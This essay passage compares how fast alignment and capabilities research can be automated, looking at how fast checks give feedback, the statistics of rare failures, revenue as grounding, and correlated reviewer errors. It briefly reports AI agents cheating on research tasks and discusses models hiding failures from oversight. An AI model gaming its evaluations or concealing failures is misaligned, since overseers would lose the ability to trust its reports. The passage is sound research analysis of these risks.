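| Task | Subject | What settled the result | Time and cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun | Capabilities | Validation loss | 1.4 H200-hours per run | Passed a human record |
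| Weak-to-strong supervision | Alignment | Correct labels | Under 2 hours, up to $45 per run | PGR of 0.97, against 0.23 |
| Ten alignment failures | Alignment | Benchmarks, some graded by a model | 30 minutes, about $8 per method before evaluation | 26–96% of the gap closed |
| Matching SDPO | Capabilities | Measured performance | About $8,900 per model | 15% of the human gain |
| Tabular-data paper | General machine learning | An author's review | Six days, $1,304 plus the review | 1 out of 6 |
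| Persona paper | Closer to alignment | An author's review | Six days, $1,522 plus the review | 2 out of 6 |

Agents succeeded at two alignment tasks with quick checks and failed at a capabilities task with longer ones. The speed and cost of the checks fit these results better than whether the task concerned alignment or capabilities.

But the successful tasks had other advantages. Agents could make progress on them by improving known methods, while the SDPO task and the two papers required something new. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed relied on one published technique, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The alignment tasks also used small models with a lot of room for improvement, whereas contestants had already optimised the speedrun heavily. The percentages in the last column measure different things, so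 they can't show which field progressed faster.

A fast check and a modest compute budget don't guarantee success either. *ResearchGym* (2026) tested a GPT-5 agent on five research tasks, with up to 24 hours on one GPU and the original papers' own scoring programs. The agent beat the existing methods in only one of 15 runs, and its progress typically levelled off after about nine hours. GPT-5 is much weaker than the models in the later studies, so the agent's level of research skill may also explain the result.

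*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure separately how well a model chooses experiments. One model designs the experiments and a fixed coding agent carries them out, with a limit of 40 H100-hours or 120 hours of elapsed time. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the compute has twice the expert's *experimental taste*. Across eight AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed about 43% of the compute that the best human attempts used. Better judgment about what to try next can therefore make up for checks that take more compute, at least when a score eventually shows whether the choice was right.

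Researchers chose nearly all of these tasks because they could score them. Wen and colleagues note that most current alignment research can't be scored this way, so success on weak-to-strong supervision can't show how agents would do in the rest of the field. The studies also differed in model, budget and difficulty. A cleaner experiment would give agents the weak-to-strong problem again with the same compute, but delay every score by a day for half of them. If those agents fell far behind, the delay would be the cause.

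### Alignment questions with slow answers

It takes a long time to check whether an alignment improvement survives later training. A developer may reduce a model's deception early and then train it for weeks to write software or run a business. The later training could weaken the improvement, and a test run before that training wouldn't show it.

Sonnet 5 tried its 50 solutions in about 60 hours. If the later training takes two weeks, putting all 50 through it one after another would take almost two years, and doing it all at once would require 50 times the compute of one run. Checking only the best solution is feasible and would show whether that solution lasts. But it would not help an agent search for solutions that last, because the agent would get one result instead of 50.

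A team could use a day of later training as a proxy, but it would still need some full-length runs to check it against.

Rare failures are hard to measure even without any later training. Comparing two training methods takes many more trials than the rule of three requires for one. If the failure rates are p₁ and p₂ and both are small, the variance of a single trial is about equal to its failure rate, so the sample-size rule becomes

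n = (p₁ + p₂)(z_α + z_β)² / (p₁ − p₂)².

If one method fails at a rate of p₁, detecting that another method halves that rate takes about 47/p₁ trials of each method with the usual test. That is 4,700 trials of each when p₁ is one in 100, and 470,000 when it is one in 10,000.

A company can run this many trials when each is a short conversation, because it can run many at once. But Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when agents work for days. If a trial lasts two days and costs $4 an hour, 470,000 trials cost about $90 million for each method. Chen and colleagues suggest that alignment might therefore keep improving, but more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

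The researchers' own benchmarks could not reveal rare failures. The researchers chose models that started below 90% on each benchmark, to leave room for improvement. The benchmarks averaged about 200 examples, and a perfect score on 200 examples shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1.5%.

Researchers can try to make rare failures more common in tests. If a tool such as Petri generates situations that raise the failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the comparison needs a hundredth as many trials. The result is a proxy, because a method that halves failures in those situations may not halve them in ordinary use. The tool may also miss the situations that would trigger failures nobody has thought of.

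### Revenue as a final check

There are at least three possible explanations for the difference between the fields besides the speed of checks. A reader suggested one in a reply to Carlsmith, whose scale runs from number-go-up research to conceptual research. The reader argued that people can ultimately check capabilities against something easy to measure, such as revenue or the world's output of chips and electricity, but can evaluate alignment only with judgment that may be wrong. The reader added that capabilities researchers can recover from a failure and try again. Carlsmith broadly agreed, and thought it very possible that capabilities research is easier to automate.

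Revenue, however, is a slow and noisy check. A company's sales depend on its prices, competitors and marketing, so nobody can use them to choose between two optimizers. Sales can eventually expose a misleading proxy, though, because a lab has reason to distrust a benchmark if its models keep improving on it but customers don't find them more useful. Under this explanation, grounding matters more than speed, because even a slow outcome can keep a field working in the right direction.

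Alignment has some outcomes of this kind too. Users notice when a model flatters them or invents facts, and a developer can learn from their complaints. The contrast with capabilities is strongest for failures that a model hides or that nobody could recover from.

### Feedback that is safe to collect

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at AISI, also centers on recovery. It argues that sparse feedback is a fairly similar problem in both fields, but that alignment may lack outcomes that are both direct and reasonably safe to observe.

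The note gives the example of training an AI system to make money. A developer could score it on imaginary trades, then on real trades, and finally on the value of a whole company. Each score is closer to the real goal but riskier, though the developer can learn and try again even after the riskiest. There may be no similar series of tests for whether a system more capable than people is aligned. Releasing it would show whether it was, but could be catastrophic if it wasn't.

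The two Anthropic studies can't refute this, because a misbehaving model with 2 billion parameters does little harm and a researcher can train another one. They show what agents can do when getting feedback is already safe. Faster experiments wouldn't remove the danger either, since a catastrophic release is just as unacceptable if the result arrives in a day.

Much then depends on how far lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones, which the note treats as a central disagreement. If each model differs only a little from the last, safe tests on today's models are a good proxy for tests on future ones. One commenter on the note expects such small differences because AI progress has been rapid but continuous. But if new abilities bring new kinds of failure, the safe tests could miss the failures that matter most.

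### Errors that reviewers share

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, put more weight on bias in human judgment. They agree that capabilities research has tighter feedback loops than alignment research, which lacks safe ones. But they focus on *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which lack clear criteria for success and which people systematically misjudge.

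An important example is combining evidence about whether a new model is safe. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared false assumption makes all five miss it, the overall chance is at least 5%. Knight and Leveson found this problem when different versions of a program failed on the same inputs. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse when AIs do the research, because copies of one model share their training and tend to make the same errors.

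Bowkis and colleagues also argue that training AI systems to produce work that people approve of leaves mainly the errors that people can't see. Wen and colleagues' experience partly supports this, since none of them had predicted how the agents would cheat. But they found the cheating afterwards, and the experts who graded the two papers had no trouble recognising bad work. Bowkis and colleagues' argument applies most strongly to later systems, whose work will be harder to follow.

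*Alignment is not solved* is more optimistic. It suggests that researchers could write a detailed rubric for some fuzzy tasks, let agents optimise against it, and revise it whenever the agents find a way to cheat. It also argues that people need only a system they can trust that is about as good as they are at alignment research, and don't have to align a superintelligence directly. They could read and understand such a system's work.

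A good rubric would turn a slow expert judgment into a fast check, the kind that Sonnet 5 improved against in 60 hours. It is uncertain whether the rubric would be accurate enough. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues repeatedly rejected papers that the experts also rejected, but they might have rejected good papers too. To find out, someone would have to test them on a mix of good and bad papers that experts had already graded, and that grading takes days per paper.
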